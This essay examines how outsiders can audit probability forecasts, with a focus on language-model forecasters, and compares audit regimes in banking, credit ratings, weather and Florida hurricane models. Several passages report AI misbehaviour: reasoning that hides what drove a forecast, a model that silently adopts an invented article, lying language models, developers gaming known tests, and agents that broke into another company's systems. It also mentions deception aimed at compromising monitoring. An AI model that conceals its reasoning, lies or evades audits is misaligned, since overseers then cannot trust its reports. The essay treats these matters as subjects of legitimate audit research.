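When the forecaster is a language model, it is unclear which number counts as its own estimate. Asked whether Alder will flood tomorrow, a model might write "30%", while the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, called token probabilities, might put "yes" at 55% and "no" at 45%. If an auditor asks for a yes or no 100 times, the model might answer yes 70 times. When the answer is a single word, the share of yes answers at the standard sampling setting roughly matches the token probabilities. When the model reasons first, the two can differ because each run may reason differently. Customers usually see only the written number. Counting repeated answers requires query access, and token probabilities are visible only if the provider reveals them.

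*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared these signals on 23 open models, using 1,000 exam questions in each of seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten repeated answers, then by phrases such as "probably", converted to numbers using human ratings. Written percentages were the worst. In some cases the models expressed less than 25% confidence in their chosen answer, although a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

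When the researchers removed the answer options, token probabilities became less well calibrated than verbal phrases, with a calibration error of 0.54 against 0.49. Both are very poor. Terranova and colleagues attribute the token probabilities' error to their measuring how fluent a sentence is. Access to token probabilities therefore doesn't necessarily give an auditor a better forecast.

Small models can state confidence far above their token probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports stated confidence 25 to 60 points above token probability on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion weights state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time under simple prompts, whether they are right or wrong.

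These results don't show that token probabilities are always the better guide. A review by Steyvers and Peters, summarised in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), found stated confidence less reliable in general. But *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites studies with opposite conclusions, including one from 2023 in which stated confidence was better calibrated. It also finds that changing how researchers measure the two can reverse their ranking, even when the model's answers stay the same.

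Calibration may also depend less on the method for forecasting questions than for exam questions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* found that most models' calibration stayed stable when researchers changed the prompt or the method of estimating probabilities. But two equally well calibrated methods can give different probabilities for every question, so a customer who acts on tomorrow's probability for Alder needs to know which method produced it.

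### Reading a forecast from inside the model

With full access, an auditor can examine a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing a question. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) did this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* for Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small language model trained to forecast. The model answers questions about future events and outputs a probability that its answer is right. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input, to estimate the same probability.

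On about 3,000 answers, the calibration error was 0.093 for the stated probabilities and 0.044 for the probe. Answers with a stated probability of 93% were correct 70% of the time. The same method also reduced the error on two general models that had not been adapted for the task, from 0.287 to 0.054 for GLM-4.7-Flash and from 0.255 to 0.102 for GLM-4.5-Air.

The results for Eternis-Forecaster don't establish that the model represents the right probability internally and states a different one, because the probe and the stated number were equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probe was better calibrated, but anyone with the record could get much of that advantage by reading a stated 93% as 70%. GLM-4.5-Air is a better case for internal access, because its probe also separated right from wrong answers clearly better than the stated number did. That advantage remained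 after the researchers removed runs in which the model had written down a probability partway through its reasoning.

Sarfati and colleagues trained the GLM probes on nearly 4,000 questions whose outcomes they knew. A probe's estimate therefore combines the model's activations with the record of what happened, and is not a probability that was already there. A difference between that estimate and the probability the model states isn't proof of concealment.

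Internal access also matters for explaining why a model made a particular forecast. Companies can publish a model's written reasoning, but that reasoning may not show what drove the forecast. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from a model's prompt one at a time. In 460 cases the forecast moved by more than five points, and in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs on the same prompt. Some of these forecast shifts may be due to chance, because the researchers averaged only three runs per prompt. If single forecasts have a standard deviation of ten points, the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about eight.

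The model disclosed its use of false evidence much more often. When the researchers inserted one invented article, the model adopted and cited it on 81% of questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on 2.5%. The disclosure is reassuring about the model's honesty, but adopting an invented article so often is a worrying sign about its judgment.

In a larger version of the model, reasoning seems to have had little effect on the answers. On 67% of test questions, the model, when forced to answer at once, gave the same answer it usually reached after reasoning, with nearly the same confidence. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. These experiments require control over the prompt but not access to the activations, so a company could let auditors run them without revealing its weights.

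### An audit through queries alone

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how much an auditor can find by asking questions. They trained eight models on data from a large clinical trial to predict death or disability after a stroke. They then made three faulty copies of each, giving 24 models with a planted flaw. Each flaw lowered the predicted risk for one group of patients, reversed the effect of an established risk factor, or added an abrupt jump in risk at some age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

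GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which had flaws. It could only send invented patients to a model and see the predictions. A program judged the reports by rules that Liu and Yang fixed beforehand. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the evidence amounts to 23 of 24 flaws found. It missed only the weakest reversal. It also wrote formulas that reproduced the models' predictions more closely than a statistician's standard approximation did.

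When Liu and Yang gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two neural networks, the accuracy of its formulas rose only slightly, from 0.947 to 0.951, where 1 is perfect. Neither network had planted flaws, so the comparison doesn't show whether weights would help to find a flaw.

False alarms were the main weakness. The program could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60% of those failed the check. Most of the failures described something real but small, such as minor steps in models that work by steps, but 15% of the 1,089 described something the program could not find in the model at all. On the unaltered models, 21 of 24 runs listed at least one problem. A company could reasonably dispute most of such a report, although the planted flaw came first on the list in 68 of the 69 successful runs.

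The test was also easier than a real audit. The flaws were large, and the prompt named the three types to look for. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to look for them found all 24. Every group with a lowered risk contained at least 6% of patients, so the auditor had many chances to come across one. Random queries would take much longer to hit a rarer flaw, and if the flaw depends on one exact combination of inputs, an auditor without the code has no realistic chance of finding it.

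### Four levels of access, one test

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives a precise account of what each kind of access adds. In its hypothetical test, a medical board receives patients' files, each with an outcome. In some files the outcome is what really happened, and in the others a computer has drawn it at random using the probability that the prediction program gave that patient. The program passes if the board can't tell the two kinds apart.

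For the flood company, each file describes a town and a day's weather, with "flood" or "no flood" attached. A test A reads a file and either accepts or rejects it. For a chosen list of tests and a tolerance ε, the company passes if every test on the list satisfies

|P(A accepts a file with the real outcome) − P(A accepts a file with a simulated outcome)| ≤ ε.

The levels differ in what the tests may use besides the file and its outcome.

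| Level | What the auditor also sees | A fault it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing | Winter forecasts that are too low on average |
| Sample access | The forecast for each file | Winter forecasts of 10% and 30% that both precede floods 20% of the time |
| Oracle access | Forecasts for any case the auditor invents | A forecast for one town that conflicts with what the company would say about the next town upstream |
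| Code access | The program itself | A line that treats missing gauge readings as zero, which leads the auditor to check the days with missing readings |

Dwork and colleagues show that passing with sample access is essentially the same as multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group on a list. Passing with no access requires only a correct average in each of those groups. In the table's winter example, the two forecasts average 20% if they are equally common, so an auditor who sees only files and outcomes and groups them by season finds nothing wrong.

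Oracle access, the most powerful kind of query access, lets an auditor use the company's own forecasts in place of calculations too large for the auditor to do. Suppose many towns lie along one river. Working out the level at the last town from rainfall alone takes a huge calculation, but working it out from the levels at the town above takes a small one. An auditor with an ordinary laptop can't do the huge calculation, but can ask for the company's forecasts for the town above, do the small calculation, and compare the result with what happened at the last town.

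Dwork and colleagues prove that the type of access can make a large difference. With sample access, some reasonably simple forecaster can always pass a list of simple tests, however complicated the weather. With oracle access, there are processes for which no fast forecaster can pass even a list of fast tests, under a standard assumption in the theory of computation. They see this as scientific grounds for giving auditors query access as well as past predictions. The proof uses processes built for it, so it doesn't show how much query access would add for real rivers.

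An auditor with code access can still pass a forecaster whose probabilities are wrong. Suppose floods are certain on half the days and impossible on the rest, but nobody can perform the calculation needed to tell these days apart. A forecaster that always says 50% will pass every test anyone can carry out, with or without its code.

Adding tests brings the requirement closer to matching the true probabilities. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022) note in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* that if the list includes every possible test, the largest gap equals the average distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities. No auditor could collect enough outcomes to run every possible test, but long lists are practical. By a standard bound, about 2,100 independent files are enough to measure how often each of 1,000 tests accepts real files to within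 five percentage points, with 95% confidence in all the measurements at once. A million tests need only about 3,500 files.

That five-point tolerance allows large errors about a single town. If Alder makes up 2% of the files and every forecast for it is 50 points too low, the test for floods in Alder shows a gap of only one point, and the company passes. An auditor who wants to check the Alder forecasts therefore has to set a much smaller tolerance for that test and collect more files.

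### Whether black-box audits are enough

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need to do more than query a system. A system has too many possible inputs to test, so auditors pick the ones that seem relevant and miss strange failures. Queries also don't let them examine parts of the system separately, such as a filter that changes a model's answers before release. A developer who knows the tests can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. With access to the model's weights, auditors can search for failures by calculating which changes to an input would do the most damage, or retrain a copy to bring out hidden abilities. Training data, documentation and the company's own test results help them decide where to look.

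Casper and colleagues' most useful example for forecasting is a test of whether a model changes its answers to suit a user's politics. An auditor who can only query the model can try many conversations and report finding no sign of this. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can train a classifier to detect from them whether the user has revealed a political leaning. If no classifier can, the model is unlikely to be acting on that information. An auditor could use the same test on the flood company's claim that it ignores the weather service's forecasts. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect, and a classifier can also fail because the auditor trained it badly.

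Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms commercially, rejected the argument in her 2024 blog post *Black box auditing is fine*, on mathbabe. She says she uses all the historical data she can get, which shows how the system treated actual people, instead of inventing inputs. In her view, an auditor should determine whether something is going wrong, and the engineers who fix it should find out why. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, its internal reasoning doesn't matter to her.

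O'Neil is right about last year's calibration. If floods followed 30% of the 30% forecasts in every town and season, those forecasts were calibrated, even if the method was odd. Her argument is weaker for a flood higher than any on record, because no historical data covers it and a customer still wants to know what the company would forecast. Her audits also rely on records that companies hand over or regulators demand, which the public usually doesn't have.

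Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured the trade-off on three tasks. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make, and how much of a model it could see. The table shows the effect of queries and access. Scores for manipulation and lies are on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect).

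| Task | Effect of more queries | Effect of more access |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far a model's average predictions differ between two groups | Reduces the error by 0.04 to 0.10 with a large enough auditor | Reduces the error by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detect when a developer reports the model's answer to a different case | None if the auditor sees only yes-or-no predictions | Raises the score from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average |
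| Detect lies by language models | Adds 0.17 without activations, 0.06 with them | The layer nearest the output adds 0.13, and each deeper layer at most 0.01 |

Data replaced access almost completely in the first task. This makes sense because a difference between two averages depends only on the model's outputs, and the difficulty is collecting enough of them. Measuring calibration is similar, but it also requires outcomes. A larger auditor also helped in the first task, but much less in the others.

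In Goyal and colleagues' study, no amount of data helped an auditor who saw only the yes-or-no prediction to detect substituted answers. But that auditor judged each answer on its own. An auditor who compared many answers might do better, for example by noticing that the flood forecast for Alder falls when the river rises. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that other methods could get more out of the same resources.

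In detecting lies, auditors with 3,000 conversations and no activations scored 0.90, slightly worse than the 0.92 scored with 100 conversations and one layer of activations. Extra data made up for the missing layers in one of the four language models, Mistral. Generalising was harder. The best-resourced auditors scored 0.99 on the type of lie they had trained on but 0.67 on new types, and more data often lowered their score on new types. Deep access helped them detect a fault they already had examples of, but an auditor who doesn't know what is wrong has no such examples.

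### How much assurance each level of access buys

If an auditor's access should match the claim being checked, auditors and customers need a common scale. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of the leading AI companies.

| Level | Typical time and access | What could still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months; queries to several versions of a system, token probabilities and some private documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
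| 2, moderate | At least months; a partial view of internals, sample logs, decision records and staff interviews | Undisclosed systems and long-running concealment |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models, training data and logs, with continuous monitoring | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

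At the lowest level, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. Checking the flood company's claim that one model made every forecast would require at least the next level, at which auditors check that the model they examined is the one in use and repeat some of the company's own tests. Repeating the tests can also reveal that a company published only its favourable results.

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described the lowest level of audit, level 1, as achievable and the two highest as not yet feasible. It estimated, very roughly, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the highest levels several million dollars a year. These estimates are for companies with many large models, and a firm with one flood model would be simpler to examine.

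Real investigations can have less access than the scale assumes. Goyal and colleagues report that after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers could investigate seven questions agreed in advance, but they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

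### What weights and code leave open

Suppose the flood company gives the auditor everything, including its code, weights, training data and logs. The auditor can calculate the forecast for any town in any weather and confirm that no employee has altered the published numbers. But these checks don't show that floods follow 30% of the 30% forecasts. The code can be exactly what the company says it is and still produce forecasts that are too high, as with the model built before the upstream dam opened.

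Liu and Yang's stroke study shows that even an accurate reading of a model may reveal little about the world. They asked GPT-6 Astra to list relationships in the eight unaltered models that doctors would not expect, such as two symptoms being more dangerous together than separately, and it listed 601. When Liu and Yang tested these on patients who entered the trial later, 68 held (11%), compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. Keeping only those that also held in the training data raised the share to 33%, about the same as the 30% for a simple statistical scan that used no language model. The models predicted outcomes reasonably well overall, but many of their finer details were noise, and GPT-6 Astra's list included that noise.

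Internal access helps the auditor decide which outcomes to test the model on. The training data and the dates of each version show which floods the company already knew about when it built the model, so the auditor can leave those out.

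## Disclosure rules that would make the claims checkable

Few customers will ever inspect the flood company's system, and an auditor who does still has to compare its forecasts with floods. What everyone else can learn depends on what the company publishes. The table lists the minimum the company would have to disclose for an outsider to test each property.

| Property | What the company must publish | Strongest finding an outsider could then reach |
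|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Every forecast with its date, unrounded; the exact question and the way of deciding the outcome, both fixed beforehand | How often floods followed last year's 30% forecasts; a refutation of the general claim, with a stated risk of error |
| Resolution | The same log, beside a free public forecast issued at the same hour | Whether the company did better than the free forecast over that period |
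| Coherence | Unrounded probabilities for events that logic connects, such as each town, "both" and "either" | Proof that a given morning's list is coherent, or that it isn't |
| Joint forecasts | The chance that pairs of towns flood together | A refutation of the company's view of how often floods coincide |
| Conditional forecasts | The forecast, its condition, and the way of deciding whether the condition occurred | Calibration on the days when the condition occurred, and nothing about other days |
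| Calibration within groups | The circumstances of each case when the company made the forecast, including any change by hand | A kind of day on which the forecasts are wrong |
| Time consistency | Every successive forecast for an event, with the time after which the company used no new data | A predictable pattern in the revisions of one version |
| One system throughout | A name for each version and the date of each change | A separate record for each version, if the names are honest |
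| Behaviour on new cases | Answers to some questions that the auditor chooses | A contradiction, or an upper limit on how common a fault is |

The company can show that the log is complete and correctly dated by publishing a commitment every evening for a list of questions it announced in advance. It also needs a rule for missing forecasts, because otherwise it could skip days when the weather was hard to predict and blame a computer fault. *Internal models approach*, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's international standard for banks that measure trading risk with their own models, already has such a rule and counts a day without a usable risk figure as a failed forecast.

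Even a complete log of forecasts can mislead if the rules for recording outcomes are loose. If the company can decide afterwards which high readings were gauge faults, it can remove inconvenient floods from the record without deleting any forecasts. The rule should name the gauge, the water level that counts as a flood, and someone outside the company who decides whether a flood occurred if the gauge breaks.

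Rounding does the most damage to forecasts of rare events. Probabilities of 0.4% and 0.1% both round to 0%, though an insurer would want to charge four times as much to cover the 0.4% risk. Scores from 1 to 10, like First Street's, are even harder to test, because outsiders can't compare a score with how often floods happen unless the firm states which probabilities it stands for.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, suggest identifying each version with an arbitrary label that reveals nothing about it. They explain that auditors need such labels because the version that does best in an audit may not be the one that sells best, so a company can gain by showing evaluators one version and selling customers another.

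### Letting the auditor choose

The company decides which pairs of towns to publish, so it can avoid the ones that would expose it. But it may reasonably refuse to give away all 1,225 pairs if it sells them. As one compromise, the company could commit to all the pairs every evening, with a separate salt for each. The auditor would then draw 20 at random for the company to reveal, and the other 1,205 would stay private. If the company has filled in a tenth of the pairs with impossible numbers, the auditor has about an 88% chance of finding one on the first evening and more than a 98% chance within two evenings.

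That draw tests coherence, so a company could still pass by filling in numbers that are coherent but wrong. Comparing the numbers with outcomes would reveal those errors over time. For weather that hasn't occurred, such as a river above its highest recorded level, the auditor has to invent cases and see what the company forecasts.

Invented cases lose their value once the company has seen them. Bucknall and colleagues argue that discussions of access mostly concern the developer's secrets and neglect the evaluator's, such as test questions and methods. A developer that runs its own system on an evaluator's questions can record them and later train on them. For that reason, they note, the organisers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test ran OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of problems and withheld their fully hidden set. The flood auditor should therefore invent new cases for every audit.

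### What can be public

The company can publish the log, the definitions, the version names, the data cut-off times and the commitments, because subscribers already see the forecasts and the rest reveals little about the method. It can delay publication to protect its sales. A one-day delay would be enough, since a flood forecast for Tuesday has no commercial value on Wednesday.

Code, weights, raw inputs and personal records belong in a confidential review. The public log can mark which forecasts an employee changed by hand, while the reasons go to the reviewer. Only the reviewer can confirm that these marks and the log's version names are accurate.

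### Why totals are a poor substitute for cases

Instead of a log, a company may offer totals, such as a table showing how many floods followed its forecasts in each probability band. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, tested how different kinds of data limit what auditors can detect. They trained models on records of about 26,000 people on parole in Georgia, mostly to predict reoffending, and about 222,000 New Yorkers, mostly to predict public health insurance coverage. They simulated audits to check whether each model treated racial groups differently.

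Audits based on each group's totals stayed accurate when Zaccour and colleagues added random noise to protect privacy, unless the noise was extreme or the sample small. Audits based on individual records gave misleading results when the company released fewer records. Cutting the sample by 70% reduced the share of estimates within the full audit's margin of error from 100% to 68%. When the true gap between the groups was seven percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500 showed a gap in the wrong direction.

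Missing details could be just as harmful. If the records lacked an important input, an auditor who had to run the model on them could get misleading results, but the missing input made no difference if the records already contained the model's predictions. The flood log should therefore contain the forecasts themselves, not just the weather data needed to recompute them.

Auditors need individual records because even accurate totals answer only the questions they were compiled to answer. Zaccour and colleagues chose their question first and then compiled totals to answer it. An auditor who receives only totals by probability band can't check how the forecasts performed in winter or on days after snow, or whether Thursday's forecasts improved on Sunday's. The auditor also can't judge chance variation, because the totals don't show whether the floods came on many separate days or in a few storms.

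Totals alone can refute a claim. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined a fraud-detection algorithm for childcare benefits using only counts of its past decisions for each gender. Zaccour and colleagues report that the analysis was used as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. Where privacy rules out a public log, the auditor should at least choose which totals the company produces.

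### Four regimes already at work

Several industries already have outside checks on forecasts, with very different consequences for failure.

| Regime | What the forecaster discloses | Who checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' trading-risk models | Daily loss limits and the gains or losses that followed, for the supervisor | National bank supervisors | A higher capital requirement, then a ban on the model |
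| US credit ratings | Rating histories and default rates, for the public | Anyone | No automatic penalty |
| Weather forecasts | The forecasts themselves, for the public | Anyone with station readings | No formal penalty |
| Florida's hurricane models | A public application, plus trade secrets for reviewers only | A state commission and its team of experts | Insurers can't use the model to set rates |

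### Banks: 250 days and three zones

Each day, a bank that uses its own model states its value at risk, the loss it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. Supervisors look at the last 250 trading days and count the exceptions, which are days when the bank lost more than its value at risk. A sound model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. The number of exceptions sets a multiplier for the capital the bank must hold. The chances in the table follow from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, which treats the days as independent.

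| Exceptions | Zone | Capital multiplier | Chance if the true rate is 1% | Chance if it is 2% | Chance if it is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 5 to 9 | Amber | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

No single cutoff reliably separates sound models from unsound ones. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject more than a tenth of the sound ones. If they waited for ten, they would miss a model with three times the stated rate of exceptions 78% of the time. The committee therefore uses the amber zone for results that either a sound or an unsound model could produce, and encourages supervisors to ask the bank for more information about them. In the red zone, the supervisor automatically raises the multiplier or may ban the model.

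The higher multiplier partly corrects for a limit that appears too low. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the bank's 1% limit is really a 2% limit. If daily results follow a bell curve, the true 1% limit is about 13% larger, and the multiplier rises by 13%, from 1.50 to 1.70. A customer who reads a flood forecaster's 75% as 55% is making the same kind of correction.

The standard also requires a bank to calculate a hypothetical result for each day, the gain or loss if it had held the previous evening's positions. The bank's actual result includes fees and trades made after it stated the limit, and steady fee income can hide a bad model. Supervisors count exceptions against each result and use the larger number. Alder's flood gates pose the same problem, since they change the outcome after the forecast, but nobody can calculate exactly how high the water would have risen with the gates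 open.

The standard uses internal data to test whether the risk model resembles the systems that the bank trades with, which counting exceptions can't show. Each trading desk compares the daily profits that its risk model implies with those from its main pricing systems, and it loses the right to use the model if the rank correlation between the two falls below 0.7.

It is doubtful that this works well. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly records from large American, Canadian and European banks for 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the 0.63 expected from a sound model. But the average was 0.09 before the financial crisis, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 afterwards. Anyone who saw only the overall average would have missed the failure in the years when accurate limits mattered most.

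Begley and colleagues also found that banks understated risk when capital was scarce. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, about twice the average number. Stating a lower limit saves capital at once, while any penalty comes later. Weak banks might also have weak models, so Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the line between green and amber. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it, and model quality is unlikely to change so sharply between four exceptions and five. Turbulent markets could explain part of that gap, since exceptions tend to come in runs, but probably not most of it.

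### Credit ratings: public histories, no pass mark

A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. The agencies don't state a probability, so outsiders must infer what each grade means from the defaults that followed. American rules give them the data. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Rating History Files Publication Guide* (2016) explains that registered agencies must publish the histories of individual ratings outstanding on or issued after 15 June 2012. The rule, which took effect in June 2015, lets agencies wait one year before publishing changes to ratings that the borrower paid for and two years for others, so agencies that sell ratings to subscribers can still charge for them.

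Agencies also publish default rates for each grade over one, three and ten years, but sometimes a grade contains very few ratings. One table in the *2025 Form NRSRO Annual Certification* (2025) of Egan-Jones, a smaller American agency, covers one AAA rating, two at AA+ and four at AA. With four ratings, the default rate can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so a table with this few ratings can't show whether the true rate is 0.1% or 5%.

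Evidence on whether regulation improved credit ratings is mixed. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 increased rating agencies' legal liability, oversight and disclosure. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found no sign that the Act made corporate bond ratings more accurate. Agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades carried less information. But Ahmed, Wang and Xu (2024) found that ratings came to depend more on companies' financial figures and got better at predicting defaults.

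Neither result isolates the effect of disclosure, because the law changed several things at once. Dimitrov and colleagues also published before the rule on rating histories took effect, so their finding isn't evidence against that rule. It does show how a forecaster may respond to blame. An agency that fears punishment for missed defaults can lower every rating, just as the flood company could raise every forecast. A log would reveal this, because floods would follow the 30% forecasts less than 30% of the time.

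### Weather: anyone can check

Weather forecasting has the simplest arrangement. The forecasts are public, stations record what happened, and outsiders can compare the two without permission. Bickel and Kim did this in 2008 with forecasts from The Weather Channel, a private company. Without using its model, they found that the forecasts tended to overstate the chance of rain, especially in the warm months.

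Forecasts have also improved. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet estimated in 2015 that their useful range had grown by about a day per decade. Better satellites, computers and physics explain most of that gain. No comparable weather service went without verification, so we can't tell how much checking contributed. But forecasters use the scores to decide which model changes to keep, so it probably helped.

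These conditions are hard to copy. Weather services issue thousands of forecasts a day and learn the outcomes within days. Hurricane losses are much rarer, so Florida reviews the model itself.

### Florida: secret models, public votes

Florida created its Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995 to judge the computer models that insurers use to set home insurance rates. The *2025 Florida Statutes* (Florida Senate, 2025) require insurers to use methods or models that the commission has accepted, without adjusting them. Trade secrets that modelling companies give to the commission are exempt from the state's public-records law.

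The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) describes a review in which the company first submits a public application that includes estimated losses by postcode. A team of outside experts then visits the company, inspects its code and data, and has it run the model in front of them, so that it can't retune the model just to produce the desired results. The experts receive the numbers at the model's full precision, even where the public forms round them, and delete their notes before leaving. The commission discusses secrets in closed session but votes in public. Companies had refused to reveal secrets in open meetings, but agreed to share them once the material stayed confidential and under their control.

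Acceptance covers one version of a model and expires. Models that pass the 2025 standards lose their acceptance in November 2029. To pass, a model must reproduce without bias the losses from past hurricanes, including Irma, Michael and Ian, and Helene and Milton where data exist. In each county, error from running too few simulations must stay below 2.5% of the estimated loss.

Meeting these requirements is weaker evidence than a forecast record. The companies know the past losses when they build their models, and a live run can't reveal tuning done months earlier. The limit on simulation error ensures only that the model has calculated its own answer precisely. The commission defines an accurate model as one that meets its standards, and says that accuracy doesn't necessarily mean an exact match with known facts. The review also depends on qualified reviewers, and in November 2025 five of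 the commission's twelve seats were vacant, including those for a statistician, a meteorologist and a computer expert, though the visiting team included people from all three fields.

According to Claims Journal (2007), the modelling company RMS sought approval for a model that estimated hurricane risk over the next five years instead of the long-term average. RMS withdrew the model and went back to long-term averages after the visiting experts found that it failed several standards.

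Later weather weakly supports the decision. Hurricanes have struck Florida about 0.7 times a year since 1851, but none did in the five years from 2007. The chance of that was about 3% at the long-term average rate and about 0.7% under a model with a rate 40% higher, so the evidence favours the long-term average by about four to one. That is well short of the twenty to one needed for strong evidence in the betting test, and RMS could fairly have called the quiet spell luck.

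PropertyCasualty360 (2006) reports that some officials distrusted the private models because the public couldn't see inside them and companies might manipulate them in insurers' favour. In 2001 the legislature commissioned a public model from scientists at Florida International University, which the commission has accepted under every set of standards since 2006. Outsiders can compare the private models with it, just as they can compare the flood company with the national weather service. The commission's review doesn't cover risk scores for home buyers, which are the subject of Florida's lawsuit against First Street.

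### What the new AI laws require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a rule about forecasts. It requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to state in the instructions for use how accurate the systems are and how they measured this. High-risk uses include judging whether a person can repay a loan and pricing life or health insurance, but not forecasting floods or pricing home insurance. A lender could meet the requirement by reporting how well its system ranks borrowers, without showing that 2% of the borrowers it gives a 2% chance of default actually default. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for such uses until December 2027 at the latest. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, in force since August 2025, require documentation of tests but not evidence of calibration.

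American state laws instead address severe harms from the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. They require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois adds yearly independent audits from 2028. None of them sets a test for a system's probabilities, so a company selling AI forecasts could comply with all three without ever publishing its forecasting record.

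### Trade secrets and copying

According to a Florida Senate analysis, the companies' main objection is that if a modelling company had to publish all of a model's internal details, rivals could replicate the model and it would lose its entire value. That is a good reason to keep code and assumptions in a confidential review, and the rules above don't require companies to make either public.

Forecasts alone can still reveal a simple model. From one morning's 50 unrounded forecasts, a rival who knows the inputs could recover the weights of the ten-input logistic regression described earlier. For such a model, the rules for disclosing unrounded numbers and the circumstances of each case conflict with secrecy. The company could publish probabilities to a tenth of a percentage point, give the auditor the unrounded figures and the inputs, and commit to those figures and inputs. Rounding alone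 could then make the sum of the two town forecasts differ from the sum of "both" and "either" by at most 0.2 percentage points, so an outsider could still detect a gap of half a point. A rival could recover the weights from several months of rounded forecasts, but any subscriber could already do that today.

### Privacy

Borrowers, unlike towns, have privacy to protect. A lender that forecasts defaults could publish totals with random noise, as in the experiments by Zaccour and colleagues, so that nobody could tell whether a particular person was in the data. Suppose 1,000 borrowers each have a 2% chance of default. Chance alone makes the number of defaults vary around 20 with a standard deviation of about 4.4. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 2.8, a moderate level of protection, would raise that to about 5.3. The auditor would need roughly 30% more borrowers to get the same precision,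 which a large lender could supply. A confidential reviewer would still need individual records to look for faults that the totals can't show.

### Cost to small firms

Publishing the log costs little, since the flood company's forecasts for five days ahead would add 91,250 rows a year, which fit in one spreadsheet. On-site review costs far more, so regulators could reserve it for forecasts that set insurance rates or decide who gets a loan. Florida uses on-site review for hurricane models.

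A small firm's harder problem is lack of data. A company that covers five towns and gives each a 10% forecast on one day in twenty would need about three and a half years to collect the 315 forecasts needed to distinguish 10% from 15%. No disclosure rule can shorten that wait. A fixed pass mark would either fail small firms by chance or pass them without evidence. Something like the amber zone is fairer, with the firm publishing the range of true frequencies consistent with its record.

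### Forecasters who adapt to the test

Once a test has consequences, companies will work to pass it, and the banks show that both informed and ignorant forecasters do this. Passing the test is harder when the auditor can choose some of the questions and when the company's forecasts are compared with a free public forecast.

Under the current Basel scale, the fifth exception raises a bank's multiplier by 0.20 and the sixth by only 0.06, so a bank that has just had its fifth has much less to lose from another. Adding 0.05 for each exception up to the tenth would remove that jump. Sound banks average 2.5 exceptions a year, so their average increase would rise from 0.025 to about 0.125. Lowering the starting multiplier from 1.50 to 1.40 would offset this.
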